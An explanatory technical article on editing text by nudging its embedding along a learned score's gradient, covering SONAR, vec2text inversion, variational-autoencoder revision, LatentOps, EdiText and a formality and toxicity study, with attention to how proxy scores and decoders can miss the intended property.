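# Editing text by moving its embedding toward a learned score, and how the result can miss the intended property

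## How a text is edited by moving its embedding

A text embedding is a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers that represents a text as a point in space. A trained model, the encoder, computes these numbers, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. To edit a text, a person encodes it, moves the point by changing the numbers, and uses another model, the decoder, to turn the moved point into new text.

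The direction of the change usually comes from a learned score, which is a function, fitted to data, that takes an embedding and returns a number to raise. The number may estimate how formal or toxic a text is, or how well it will do with readers. Nudging means moving the embedding in small steps along the gradient of the score and then decoding it into text. The score is only a proxy for the intended property, which is the property of the text that the editor cares about.

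### One comment from start to finish

In *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, Wibisono and Wang (2026) edited the comment "if u dnt u'll rgret it", from a corpus of Yahoo Answers posts, to make it more formal. They used SONAR, a public encoder from Meta, to turn the comment into 1,024 numbers, and a neural network to compute a score between 0.1 and 0.9 from those numbers. They had trained the network on comments with a simulated outcome that averaged ten points higher for formal comments than for informal ones. A high score therefore meant, in effect, that a comment resembled the formal ones.

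Next they moved the vector in ten short steps, each in the direction that raised the score. SONAR's decoder turned the final vector into "If you do not, you will be sorry for it." A classifier that took no part in the optimisation then rated the formality of the decoded text from 0 to 1. Wibisono and Wang publish average ratings but not the rating for this sentence.

The new sentence is clearly more formal, with standard spelling and no contraction. It has also grown from six words to ten. Writing out "dnt" and "u'll" in full adds two words, which formal English needs. Replacing "regret" with "be sorry for" adds the other two. This paraphrase was not requested, and it makes the sentence sound slightly more like a threat.

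### The gradient step

Call the embedding a and the score f(a). The gradient ∇f(a) is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which the score rises as that coordinate grows. For a small change δ, the first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new score:

f(a + δ) ≈ f(a) + δᵀ∇f(a)

The last term equals |δ| · |∇f(a)| · cos θ, where θ is the angle between the change and the gradient. Among all changes of a given length, the one with θ = 0 makes this term largest, so the steepest way up runs along the gradient itself. That yields the update:

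a_new = a + λ∇f(a)/ν(a)

The editor chooses λ, the step size. The factor ν(a) evens out the steps between texts. Without it, texts where the score is steep would move much farther than texts where it is nearly flat. Substituting the update into the expansion gives a predicted gain of λ|∇f(a)|²/ν(a). If ν(a) is the length of the gradient, every text moves a distance λ and the gain is λ|∇f(a)|. Wibisono and Wang instead rescale the gradients to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, purely as a numerical device to make steps comparable. If this rescaling is applied across the coordinates of a single gradient, subtracting the mean tilts the step a little away from the steepest direction, but the score still rises to first order.

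This approximation holds only close to a, because the expansion leaves out a term that grows with the square of the step. Doubling λ therefore doubles the predicted gain but roughly quadruples the leading error. The usual remedy is to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each. This tracks changes in the score more accurately, but it doesn't keep the vector near the embeddings of real sentences, since ten short steps in one direction move it as far as a single long one.

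Flat regions cause a more practical difficulty. Wibisono and Wang's network ends in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any raw output into a fixed range, and most texts end up near one end of that range, where the curve is almost level. At a raw output of −10, the slope of a standard sigmoid is about 0.00005, compared with 0.25 in the middle. Only when computing the nudge, they divide the raw output by a "temperature", which is 50 in the run that produced the sentence above. This raises the slope at the same point to about 0.005, a hundred times more. For any one text, the division changes the gradient's length but not its direction. Where the score also takes a context, such as the type of thread in some of their comment-editing experiments, they hold the context fixed and differentiate only with respect to the embedding.

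The Taylor argument applies only to f, which is a function of vectors. It doesn't cover the final text, which depends on the decoder.

### A decoder trained together with its encoder

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, trained an encoder and a decoder together, starting from a machine translation model that covers 200 languages. Such a system is called an autoencoder when its output should match its input. In an ordinary translation model, the decoder has access to a separate vector for each word or word piece of the source text. SONAR's encoder averages those vectors into one, and its decoder receives only that vector, which has 1,024 entries according to *How do Multimodal Foundation Models Encode Text and Speech?* (2024).

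Training determines what survives this bottleneck. Duquenne and colleagues combined three objectives: translating a sentence, bringing the embeddings of translations close together, and restoring a sentence from a corrupted copy, the last with a weight of only 0.01. When they tried rewarding plain reconstruction more heavily, it reached 94.6 on spBLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how far two texts share the same sequences of word pieces, so a single vector can hold nearly all of a sentence's wording. But errors on a hard test of matching sentences across languages rose from 19.6% to 65.7%. The version they released keeps less of the exact wording so that the space is organised by meaning. It errs on 15.2% of that test and reconstructs at 41.7, averaged over the 200 languages.

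Encoding and decoding a text can change its wording even when the embedding isn't moved. In an example from Duquenne and colleagues, a long English sentence about a diabetes researcher came back with "chair" changed to "chairman", "cautioned" to "warned" and "early days" to "early stages", though the names and the meaning stayed the same. Anyone measuring the effect of moving an embedding needs to compare the edited text with this decode-only baseline, because otherwise they will mistake the decoder's usual synonyms for effects of the edit.

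After freezing the encoder, Duquenne and colleagues continued to train the decoder on random points on the line between the embedding of a sentence and the embedding of its translation. The decoder was therefore trained on vectors that no sentence produces. But both ends of each line mean the same thing, and a point moved along the gradient of a formality score may lie in a quite different region.

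### Inverting an encoder that has no decoder

Most encoders come without a decoder. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) introduced vec2text, a method for recovering text from the embeddings of such an encoder. The researchers were concerned about privacy, because companies store embeddings with outside services on the assumption that nobody can read them. Vec2text needs to run the encoder on new texts, but it doesn't need access to the encoder's internals. It tries to find the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target embedding, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction.

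There are too many possible texts to try them all, so vec2text starts with a draft. A language model trained on millions of pairs of texts and embeddings produces this draft from the target embedding. The encoder then embeds the draft. A second model, the corrector, takes the target embedding, the draft's embedding, the difference between the two, and the draft itself, and produces a revised draft. These two steps repeat, up to 50 times in the reported experiments. An optional beam search keeps several candidate drafts, choosing those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

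Morris and colleagues follow a sentence about a glass artist born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954 through the loop. The first draft had him born in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, with a similarity of 0.85. The second changed this to "Egeland" and 18 August 1954, with a similarity of 0.99. The third was correct except for a comma, also at 0.99, and the fourth matched exactly. To two decimal places, the draft with the wrong birthday and a non-existent birthplace scored as well as the one with a missing comma, so a high similarity is weak evidence that text edited this way has kept the facts right.

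Most of the corrector's accuracy comes from re-embedding its draft. In a test without beam search, the corrector recovered 52.0% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that was not given the embedding of its own draft recovered 4.2%. With beam search, the full method exactly recovered 92% of 32-token inputs (a token is a word or a piece of one) embedded with GTR-base, an openly available encoder for search.

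Editing is harder than inversion. In an inversion test, the target is the embedding of a real text, so an exact answer exists. Moving an embedding can produce a target that no text matches exactly, and the loop can then only find a text whose embedding is close to it. The distance that remains after the last round is a measurable sign of this problem.

### Newer encoders, longer texts and noisy vectors

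The 92% figure has been reproduced, but it applies only within narrow limits. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) reran the published vec2text models and got 94% on the same kind of input. For passages of about 81 tokens, with an older OpenAI encoder called ada-002, they found 8.1% exact matches, compared with 8.0% in the original work. A model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens also did poorly on short texts, recovering only 4.8% of 32-token texts, whereas Morris and colleagues had reported 60.9% with a model trained for that length. Seputis and colleagues used the released weights, so they confirmed the measurements but did not repeat the training.

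In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) retrained vec2text for two newer commercial encoders and, for comparison, GTR-base. They tested it on inputs of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds of correction and no beam search.

| Study | Encoder | Input | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| Seputis and colleagues | GTR-base | 32 tokens | 94.0% |
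| Morris and colleagues | ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| Seputis and colleagues | ada-002 | about 81 tokens | 8.1% |
| Elaasar and Lopes | GTR-base | 60–80 characters | 11.1% general, 14.8% health |
| Elaasar and Lopes | mistral-embed | 60–80 characters | 18.5% general, 31.6% health |
| Elaasar and Lopes | text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters | 24.5% general, 47.4% health |

The table doesn't show that newer encoders are harder to invert, because GTR-base does worse than either of them in Elaasar and Lopes's set-up, where it falls from above 90% to below 15%. The lighter search must explain part of the fall. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on far shorter ones, the kind of mismatch that hurt recovery for Seputis and colleagues. Each result comes from a single training run. When the exact words were lost, the gist usually survived. BERTScore,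 a similarity measure that gives credit for related words, stayed above 87 out of 100 on every kind of prose.

*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) recovers text from embeddings without training a new model for each encoder. A general language model proposes continuations word by word, and the search keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. A correction model, trained once and reused for every encoder, then revises the candidates. On 32-token passages and four encoders, the output scored between 50 and 60 on token F1, a 0-to-100 measure of shared words that ignores their order. The search alone turned an email about printing and a picture that was making money into "yes my picture making the money so exciting now!!!". On GTR, the correction step raised the word overlap from 32 to 54 but lowered the similarity of the embeddings from 0.94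 to 0.87, which again shows that a text can share more words with the original while its embedding is less similar.

The closest thing to a nudge in this literature is added noise, which also moves a vector away from where the encoder put it. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate. Search quality fell by only 2%, while the overlap between recovered and original text fell to 13% of its former value. Noise of that size moves a vector of length one with 768 coordinates by about 0.28. Seputis and colleagues reproduced the trend and found that rounding the coordinates to 8 bits did similar damage. On one collection of arguments, rounding reduced reconstruction from 59.1 to 19.0 BLEU (a measure of the same kind as spBLEU) with no loss in search quality. Zhang and colleagues report that their method stays effective at a noise level of 0.01,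 but it aims to recover the meaning. These results are consistent if the exact wording depends on fine details of the vector and the topic depends on its approximate position. A nudge large enough to change the style will probably disturb those details too, though none of these experiments tested vectors moved in a chosen direction.

### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy case shows how an edit can go wrong before any decoder comes into it. Suppose an embedding has only two coordinates, formality and length, and an analyst who wants a measure of formality ends up with this score:

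f(a) = 1.0 × formality + 0.5 × length

The gradient is (1.0, 0.5) everywhere. With λ and ν both equal to 1, one step adds 1.0 to formality and 0.5 to length. The score rises by 1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, while formality rises by 1.0. Drift here means any such gap between the change in the learned score and the change in the intended property of the decoded text. A smaller step would not help, because it shrinks both changes in proportion. Taylor expansion error does not contribute to the gap, because the expansion is exact for a linear score.

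Length gets some weight because it correlates with formality in the training texts and the formality coordinate is noisy. If that coordinate recorded formality perfectly, an ordinary least-squares fit would give length no weight, however strong the correlation. If true formality and length each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the formality coordinate carries noise with a variance of 0.225, the best weights for predicting true formality are 0.615 for the formality coordinate and 0.308 for length. This is the same two-to-one ratio as in the score above. Length improves the prediction because a long training text is probably more formal than its noisy coordinate indicates. No linear score ranks existing texts better, but this one is misleading for editing because padding a text raises the score without making the text more formal.

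Setting the second entry of the gradient to zero would fix the problem in two dimensions, but in a real embedding no coordinate is labelled "length". An edit that adds only formality also moves the vector further into a region where the decoder had few training examples, because short formal texts were rare in training. In the toy case, the clean step (1.0, 0) covers 1.31 standard deviations of the training data, after accounting for the correlation, while the step that also adds length covers 0.93.

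### Where the intended property can get lost

The score may misrepresent the property, as it does in the toy example, and a better decoder cannot fix this. Wibisono and Wang's formality run was a favourable case because they simulated an outcome that depended only on formality and random noise. A score trained on the behaviour of actual readers would have to separate formality from everything else that formal writers tend to do.

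Even a good score is reliable only near the data it was trained on, and following its gradient does not by itself keep the vector there. The vector can leave the training distribution, the region of vectors that the decoder was trained on and can be expected to handle. Outside that region, both the score and the decoded text are extrapolations. Researchers can measure how far a vector has moved from the training distribution, as in the control-code experiments described later.

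The decoder can also change the text. In another of Wibisono and Wang's examples, "umm no stop asking dumb questions!" became "Humpty, no. Stop asking stupid questions." They attribute such oddities to decoding. Running the original comment through SONAR without moving its embedding would show whether "Humpty" appears only after the move. Duquenne and colleagues point out a related problem: a decoder is itself a language model and can add plausible words that the embedding never contained. Encoding the decoded text again and computing its score gives a partial check. If the score was high for the moved vector but is much lower for the decoded text, decoding lost part of the edit.

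Finally, the outside classifier can be wrong. It wasn't used in the optimisation, but it was also trained on examples, and these may have the same quirks as the examples behind the score. In the toy case, a classifier trained on similar texts with similarly noisy labels could end up with the same weights. Its output would then rise by 1.25 for an edit that raised formality by 1.0, exactly matching the score it was meant to check.

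## Early sentence revision with variational autoencoders

In *Sequence to Better Sequence*, published nine years before Wibisono and Wang's study, Mueller, Gifford and Jaakkola (2017) used gradient ascent on sentence embeddings to raise a learned score. They had no general-purpose encoder like SONAR, so they trained an encoder, a decoder and a scoring model from scratch on the kind of sentence they wanted to revise. Later researchers have replaced nearly every part of this system, but they still face the problem of keeping the moved embedding where the decoder works.

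A variational autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps each sentence to a Gaussian distribution over points, and the decoder learns to rebuild the sentence from a point drawn at random from that distribution. A second training term pulls all the distributions towards one standard Gaussian centred on the origin, so that they overlap and leave few gaps between them.

The score F is a small neural network that predicts an outcome, such as how positive a sentence is, from the mean of the distribution the encoder assigns to that sentence. Mueller and colleagues trained it jointly with the encoder and decoder. They needed only sentences labelled with their outcomes, not examples of good revisions.

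Joint training carries a risk. The encoder could store the outcome in coordinates that have no effect on the decoded words, and an edit could then raise the score without changing the text. To discourage this, they added a term that draws random vectors z, decodes each one with the decoder D, encodes the result with the encoder E, and penalises any difference between the two scores:

L_inv = average over z of [F(z) − F(E(D(z)))]²

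This makes the re-encoding check described earlier part of the training. The check can't detect when F scores the decoded sentence wrongly, because both numbers come from F.

### The constraint and the case for it

To revise a sentence x₀, the method solves this problem and decodes the solution:

z* = argmax F(z), subject to q(z | x₀) ≥ α

x* = D(z*)

Here q(z | x₀) is the density of the cloud for x₀, and the user chooses α. The allowed region is an ellipsoid around E(x₀), longer in directions where the cloud is wider. Gradient ascent starts at the centre, and a barrier term keeps it inside the ellipsoid. The control-code experiments described later use a softer penalty for the same purpose.

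Without a limit on how far the embedding moves, the text stops making sense. On beer reviews, very long runs with large steps often ended in the word "excellent" repeated seven times, and other runs ended in "the the a the the the a the". The sentiment tool that supplied the outcome rates the first of these as almost perfectly positive. So the score predicted the outcome well, but a high outcome no longer indicated a good review.

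Mueller and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. The decoder returns the most likely sentence for z*, so x* is at least as likely as x₀ given z*. Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about how likely the revised sentence is overall:

p(x*) ≥ p(x₀) · p(z* | x₀) / p(z* | x*)

The constraint keeps the numerator from falling far below α if the cloud closely approximates the true distribution of z given x₀. If the denominator is also bounded, a natural sentence can't turn into an arbitrarily unnatural one.

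A further theorem shows that, with high probability, the gain in F differs from the true gain in the expected outcome by at most ε_inv + 2ε_mse. Here ε_inv is the largest change in score that decoding and re-encoding can cause, and ε_mse is the largest prediction error after setting aside the worst-predicted sentences, which have a total probability of κ. The proof requires the revised sentence to have a probability of at least κ, so that it can't be one of the sentences set aside.

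Neither guarantee is strong at the settings the paper used, so the case for the constraint rests on the experiments. In a test on artificial strings of 10 to 20 letters, a typical revised string had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³, so the predictor would have to be accurate almost without exception. The setting with the largest gains was log α = −10,000, which makes the lower bound on p(x*) practically zero. With embeddings of 256 numbers, it also lets the vector move at least 141 standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, while a typical point of the cloud lies about 16 away.

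### Beer reviews and Shakespeare

For the main experiment, Mueller and colleagues took about a million reviews from the site BeerAdvocate and split them into sentences of up to 30 words, with a vocabulary of about 5,500 words. Each sentence's outcome was its sentiment score from VADER, a rule-based program for English text. They revised 1,000 held-out sentences and measured the change in VADER score, the number of word edits, and the change in log-likelihood under a separate language model trained on the same reviews.

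| Method | VADER gain (standard deviations) | Change in log-likelihood | Word edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose region, log α = −10,000 | 0.52 | −8.8 | 2.6 |
| Tight region, log α = −1 | 0.31 | −7.6 | 1.7 |
| Ordinary autoencoder, no constraint | 0.22 | −10.2 | 3.3 |
| Random edits, best of up to 1,000 by predicted score | 0.19 | −7.7 | 3.0 |

The loose region gave the largest gain, but results varied widely between sentences (standard deviation 0.77). A fall of 8.8 in log-likelihood makes a sentence about 6,600 times less probable. The fall was nearly the same, 8.7, with an adapted decoder that always returns the original sentence when the vector hasn't moved, so reconstruction errors explain little of it. The unconstrained system also lacked the variational training and the L_inv term, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint.

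F learned to predict VADER's ratings, and VADER also scored the revised text. The edits raised VADER's rating, but no human readers judged whether the sentences had become more positive, and some of the published examples give reason to doubt it. One good revision changed "This smells pretty bad" to "smells pretty delightful!" But "i'm not sure how old the bottle is" became "i definitely enjoy how old is the bottle is", and its rating rose even more. In "the finish is a nice hoppy bitter, with ample spice", the reviewer used "bitter" as praise, yet one version of the method replaced it with "plant" and raised the rating by 1.3 standard deviations.

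In a second experiment, Mueller and colleagues trained F to separate Shakespeare's sentences from modern ones, using about 100,000 short sentences. They set the targets to 0.9 and 0.1 to avoid the flat ends of the sigmoid. They report only examples for this task. "Check the quality of the water" became "check the quality of thy water", which changes the style and keeps the content. After 10,000 steps without the constraint, the same sentence became "check the king of gloucester". Even with the constraint, "there is no such magic in man-made laws" became "there is no magic in such noble birth". Shakespeare's subject matter raises the score along with his grammar, and limiting how far the embedding moves doesn't separate the two. Mueller and colleagues concede that keeping the meaning "remains difficult for this approach".

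### LatentOps and the energy function

By 2022, researchers could start from pretrained language models. In *Composable Text Controls in Latent Space with ODEs*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022) built LatentOps, which joins a small BERT encoder to a GPT-2 decoder through an embedding of only 64 numbers. They trained a few added layers of the decoder, froze the whole autoencoder, and then trained classifiers on its embeddings. Adding an attribute therefore requires training only a new classifier, whereas Mueller and colleagues had to train all parts of their model together for each outcome.

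Each classifier i gives the probability that a vector z has the desired attribute aᵢ, for instance negative sentiment. Its energy E is minus the logarithm of that probability, so a low energy means a good match. Liu and colleagues add up the energies, with weights if needed, and define a distribution that favours vectors with low total energy and high density under the autoencoder's standard Gaussian:

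p(z, a) ∝ p_prior(z) · exp(−Σᵢ λᵢE(aᵢ | z))

To sample from it, they use an ordinary differential equation, which gives the rate at which z should change at each moment. A solver follows the equation backwards from time T to time 0. In general form it contains a term z and the gradient of log p_prior(z). For a standard Gaussian that gradient is −z, so the two cancel. With all weights equal to 1, this remains:

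dz = ½ β(t) Σᵢ ∇E(aᵢ | z) dt

Because time runs backwards, z moves against the gradient of the energy. This is nudging with several classifiers at once and a step size that follows the schedule β(t). Because of the cancellation, the equation also has no term that pulls z back towards the Gaussian or the original sentence. To edit a sentence, the solver starts from its embedding, and the result stays similar to the original only to the extent that the path is short.

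Liu and colleagues add a selection step to compensate. They create 20 slightly perturbed copies of the final vector, decode them all, and keep a sentence that has the desired attribute and shares many words with the original. 75% of sentiment edits succeeded when they chose from two copies, and 95% succeeded when they chose from 20. So a good part of the accuracy comes from choosing among decoded sentences after the gradient updates.

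Liu and colleagues trained the classifiers that steer the edits, each with about 3,700 parameters, on 200 labelled examples per class, taken from Yelp and Amazon reviews for sentiment and from the GYAFC dataset for formality. The grader, a larger BERT model that classifies the decoded text, wasn't used in the gradient steps but was trained on the same labelled collections. In describing the selection step, they don't specify which classifier judges the 20 candidates. If it was the grader, selection inflated the accuracy.

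The table gives their results for reversing the sentiment of Yelp sentences. Overlap is the edited sentence's BLEU score against the original. Perplexity measures how improbable a sentence is under a language model, so lower values suggest more fluent text.

| Text | Accuracy | Overlap | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.27 | 100 | 15.9 |
| Rewritten by people | 0.82 | 31.9 | 24.5 |
| LatentOps | 0.95 | 54.0 | 25.9 |
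| DiRR, trained on about 440,000 labelled sentences | 0.96 | 61.5 | 23.9 |
| FUDGE, which reweights next-word probabilities | 0.40 | 57.0 | 39.3 |

LatentOps nearly matched DiRR with a tiny fraction of the labels. Three human raters gave it 3.27 out of 4 for quality, against 3.13 for DiRR. However, it also scored higher on accuracy than careful human rewrites, probably because the grader gives higher scores to obvious sentiment words. Asked to make praise for a salon and its stylist Angel negative, the system produced "i would never recommend this salon and the most pathetic stylist named cynthia", which has the right sentiment but changes the stylist's name.

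Edits also interfered with one another when Liu and colleagues applied them in sequence. After a first edit, the grader rated 85% of sentences as informal, and overlap with the original was 64.2. Making the edited sentences negative reduced the informal share to 75%, and then changing them to the present tense reduced it to 61% and the overlap to 20.7. All of these tests used single sentences.

### Editing by adding and removing noise

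More recent systems often don't use the gradient of a score. *EdiText* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to restore embeddings from noisy copies. The model also receives a label for the desired attribute, such as "nontoxic". To edit a text, *EdiText* encodes it as 32 vectors of 64 numbers, adds noise up to a chosen step out of 250, and has the model remove the noise given the new label. Adding more noise erases more of the original and lets the label change the text more. For finer control, *EdiText* starts from pure noise and gives the model the original's embedding as a hint for part of the process.

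Lee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 toxic replies to questions. They graded the output with two public services, the Moderation API and the Perspective API, neither of which had supplied training labels or gradients.

| Edit | Overlap (BLEU) | Moderation toxicity | Perspective toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.810 | 0.708 |
| Noise to step 125 | 72.9 | 0.813 | 0.601 |
| Noise to step 175 | 34.7 | 0.576 | 0.450 |
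| Noise to step 200 | 7.6 | 0.105 | 0.136 |
| Noise to step 225 | 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.046 |
| Instruction to Qwen2.5-0.5B | 31.1 | 0.347 | 0.312 |

The toxicity disappears at about the same point as the original wording. At step 225, almost nothing of the reply is left, so a near-zero toxicity rating mostly shows that the model can write a harmless new text. The graders' ratings also differ for light edits. At step 125, the Perspective rating had clearly improved, but the Moderation rating had not.

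The last row shows a small language model given a plain instruction to rewrite the text. At a similar BLEU, it removed more toxicity than EdiText did at step 175. Lee and colleagues judge EdiText more favourably by comparing systems at equal Hamming distance, the number of token positions that differ. The instructed model changed 27.2 positions and EdiText changed 17.4. But one inserted word shifts every later position, so a rewrite can have a high Hamming distance even if it keeps most phrases. When people rated how well negative-sentiment edits of Enron emails kept the meaning, EdiText got 2.78 out of 5 and the instructed model 2.54, a difference within the reported margins.

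### Why small errors matter more in text than in images

Lee and colleagues borrowed their noise method from image editing, where a small error in the vector usually changes the picture only slightly. A text decoder, however, must output discrete words, so if a vector lies near the boundary between two words, such as "Angel" and "Cynthia", a small shift replaces one with the other.

Zhang (2026), in *When Latent Geometry Is Not Enough*, measured this sensitivity in a system that continues five-sentence stories. A frozen BERT encoder produces one vector per token, and the decoder predicts all tokens in parallel. As with vec2text, a cosine similarity close to 1 with the correct vectors did not guarantee the right words. Zhang also encoded a draft of the correct ending, passed it through a network that repairs noisy vectors, and recorded the average probability of the correct tokens. This was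 0.938 for a clean draft, 0.613 with 3% of the draft's tokens missing, 0.483 with 5% missing, and 0.272 with 10% missing.

These figures may exaggerate the effect. The endings have 32 token slots, so a 3% loss removes about one token. If the later tokens shift to fill the gap, they all end up in the wrong slots, and a decoder that works position by position will get many of them wrong. Zhang also studied generation, not attribute editing. A decoder that writes from left to right, like those of SONAR and LatentOps, can fit each word to the ones before it, so it may turn the same error into a fluent sentence with a wrong detail, which is harder to notice than a broken sentence.

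Wang (2026), in *Why Do Few-Step Text Latents Fail When Image Latents Work?*, reaches a similar explanation through theory. Generators that produce a vector in a few deterministic steps work for images but give incoherent text. Wang attributes this to how sharply the decoder switches between tokens, rather than to poor training or insufficient scale. If Wang is right, a more accurate path to the target vector helps little while the decoder's boundaries stay sharp. One response is to shape the space and the decoder together, as Meshchaninov, Shabalin and colleagues do in *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (ICML 2026). They train the encoder, diffusion model and decoder jointly, returning to the joint training of 2017, this time to generate text.

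## Making online comments more formal or less toxic

Mueller and colleagues trained their score to predict the property they wanted to change, such as sentiment. Wibisono and Wang train theirs to find the property of a text that most affects an outcome, such as how helpful the replies to a comment are. They test the method on formality and toxicity with simulated outcomes, so they know the right answer in advance. In the simplest tests, one direction is best for every comment.

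### Learning a feature from an outcome

Wibisono and Wang start with an instructor who wants a catalogue description that attracts more students. University records can't show how one exact description compares with another, because almost every description occurs only once. Such a comparison would be of little use anyway, since nobody wants every course to have the same description. The instructor needs to know which feature of a description raises enrolment. Wibisono and Wang call the feature with the largest effect the maximally influential feature (MIF).

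The function f(A,X) represents a feature of a text with embedding A and context X. In the comment tests, f lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and is treated as a probability. If f measured formality, a value of 0.8 could mean that 80% of raters would call the text formal.

To define the effect of a feature such as formality, suppose a random rater sorts each text into a "formal" or an "informal" pile. The first pile will contain mostly formal texts and the second mostly informal ones, with some of both in each. The effect is the difference between the two piles' average outcomes, comparing texts with the same content and context.

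A search for the largest difference could end with a tiny group of unusual texts. Wibisono and Wang therefore multiply the difference by π(1 − π), where π is the share of comparable texts in the first pile. This factor is small when either pile is nearly empty. Under their assumptions, the weighted difference averages out to a short formula, which the score f maximises:

E[f(A,X){Y − m(R,X)}]

Here Y is the outcome and R is the part of the text to hold fixed, usually its content. The baseline m(R,X) is the average outcome of texts with the same R and context X, and E is the average over all texts. The expression in braces is how much better or worse a text does than comparable texts. The formula contains no formality labels, and f makes the average large if it gives high values to texts that do better than their baseline.

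The baseline is needed when the context affects both the text and the outcome. In the first formality test, half of the comments are in casual threads and half are in threads where people seek advice. Of the comments, 30% are formal in the casual threads and 70% in the advice threads. For the simulated helpfulness score, comments get 10 points for being formal and 10 for being in an advice thread, plus random noise that averages 2.

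Formal comments then average 19 points and informal ones 5. Formality adds only 10 of the 14 points between them. The other 4 arise because formal comments are more common in threads that score higher anyway. Subtracting the average score for each type of thread keeps a comment from scoring higher just because it appears in an advice thread.

For these comments, Wibisono and Wang describe a baseline that varies with the thread but not the content. The nudge also moves the whole SONAR embedding, so no step explicitly protects a comment's content. Wibisono and Wang separate content from style only in other experiments.

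### Why a perfect formality split is worth 2.0

Wibisono and Wang also ran a test without any context, which produced the sentence "If you do not, you will be sorry for it." Its outcome is

Y = 10S + 20 + 10ξ

where S is 1 for a formal comment and 0 for an informal one, and ξ is random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Formal comments average 30 and informal ones 20. If half of the comments are formal, the overall average is 25, so formal comments are 5 points above the baseline on average and informal ones 5 points below.

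A score that separates them perfectly gives 0.9 to every formal comment and 0.1 to every informal one. The objective is then

0.5 × 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.1 × (−5) = 2.25 − 0.25 = 2.0

The "formal" pile is 90% formal and averages 29, and the "informal" pile is 10% formal and averages 21. The difference of 8, multiplied by 0.5 × 0.5, is again 2.0. A score that gave every comment the same value would get 0. The maximum depends on the bounds on f as well as on the effect of formality. If f could range from 0 to 1, a perfect split would give 2.5.

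The noise is as large as the effect, which makes the task harder than it looks from the formula. In a random pair of one formal and one informal comment, the informal one has the higher outcome about 24% of the time. Even so, the learned score achieved an objective value of 1.4 on held-out comments. The objective here equals 2.5 times the gap between the average scores of formal and informal comments, so 1.4 implies a gap of about 0.56, out of a possible 0.8.

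For comparison, Wibisono and Wang tried to find the feature with a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together. They fitted models with two to eight topics and searched for the set of topics whose comments had the best outcomes. The best split selected two topics out of five, one with words such as "men", "women" and "sex", and the other with "love", "relationship" and "married". It reached only 0.24 on held-out comments, which amounts to a difference of 1.2 points in the average outcome if the split divided the comments in half.

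People write both formally and informally about all of these subjects, so topics predict formality poorly and the topic model is a weak baseline. A simple count of missing capitals and misspelled words would probably have done much better, but Wibisono and Wang don't report such a test. The 1.4 figure measures only how well the score ranks existing comments, not whether nudging produces good new ones.

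### Why the score has flat ends

The objective pushes f towards its two limits. Let η(a,x) be the average amount by which texts with embedding a and context x beat their baseline. The objective is then the average of f(a,x) × η(a,x). If f is free to take any value for each text, the best choice is 0.9 wherever η is positive and 0.1 wherever it is negative. Intermediate values never help. (Wibisono and Wang can also fix the average of f in advance, which moves the cutoff away from zero.)

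Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being formal, given its embedding. Its expected outcome is 26, so η is +1. For a comment that is almost certainly formal, η is close to +5. Both comments get a score of 0.9, so an ideal score shows which side of the cutoff a comment is on, but not how formal it is.

The trained network came close to this pattern. It gave 79% of formal comments a score of at least 0.88 and 78% of informal comments a score of at most 0.12. It also put 4% of formal comments at the low end and 6.5% of informal ones at the high end.

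A perfect cutoff would be useless for nudging because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jump. The network's sigmoid is smooth but almost flat near its limits, so Wibisono and Wang need the temperature described earlier. At a temperature of 50, the slopes at raw outputs of 0 and −10 differ by only about 1%.

With such a high temperature, the nudge in effect follows the gradient of the raw output. But once a comment's score is close to 0.1, the objective hardly changes whether the raw output is −6 or −12, so it does little to determine how the raw output varies among very informal comments. For those comments, the direction of the nudge depends largely on how the network happens to connect the two ends, and whether that direction leads to more formal writing can be checked only in the decoded text.

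If Wibisono and Wang standardise the gradients separately for each comment, every step has the same length whatever the temperature, and the temperature mainly prevents the computer from rounding tiny gradients to zero. They take ten steps in every comment test, with a step size λ of 0.1 in the no-context and toxicity tests and 0.2 in the formality test with threads. They don't report how far the moved embeddings end up from those of real comments.

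### The comments and the graders

The formality comments come from GYAFC, a corpus of about 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences introduced in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (Rao and Tetreault, 2018). Rao and Tetreault selected informal sentences of 5 to 25 words from Yahoo Answers and paid online workers to rewrite them formally. Wibisono and Wang use the part about family and relationships, treating each sentence as a comment and assigning it to a type of thread in the simulation. Since many of the formal sentences are these workers' rewrites, a score trained to recognise "formal" comments may also learn the workers' habits.

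The toxicity experiment uses pairs of toxic comments and neutral paraphrases from *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022). *GPT-DETOX* (2024) reports that this dataset has 12,610 toxic sentences, taken from Reddit, Twitter and the Jigsaw collection of toxic comments. The simulated outcome is a priority score that a platform might use to promote constructive comments. A comment gets 10 points for being neutral and 10 for being in a "moderation-sensitive" thread. In these threads, 70% of comments are toxic, compared with 30% elsewhere.

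In this test, neutral wording adds 10 points, but neutral comments average only 6 points more than toxic ones because toxic comments are more common in higher-scoring threads. A score trained without the thread baseline would have overestimated the effect of formality and underestimated the effect of neutral wording.

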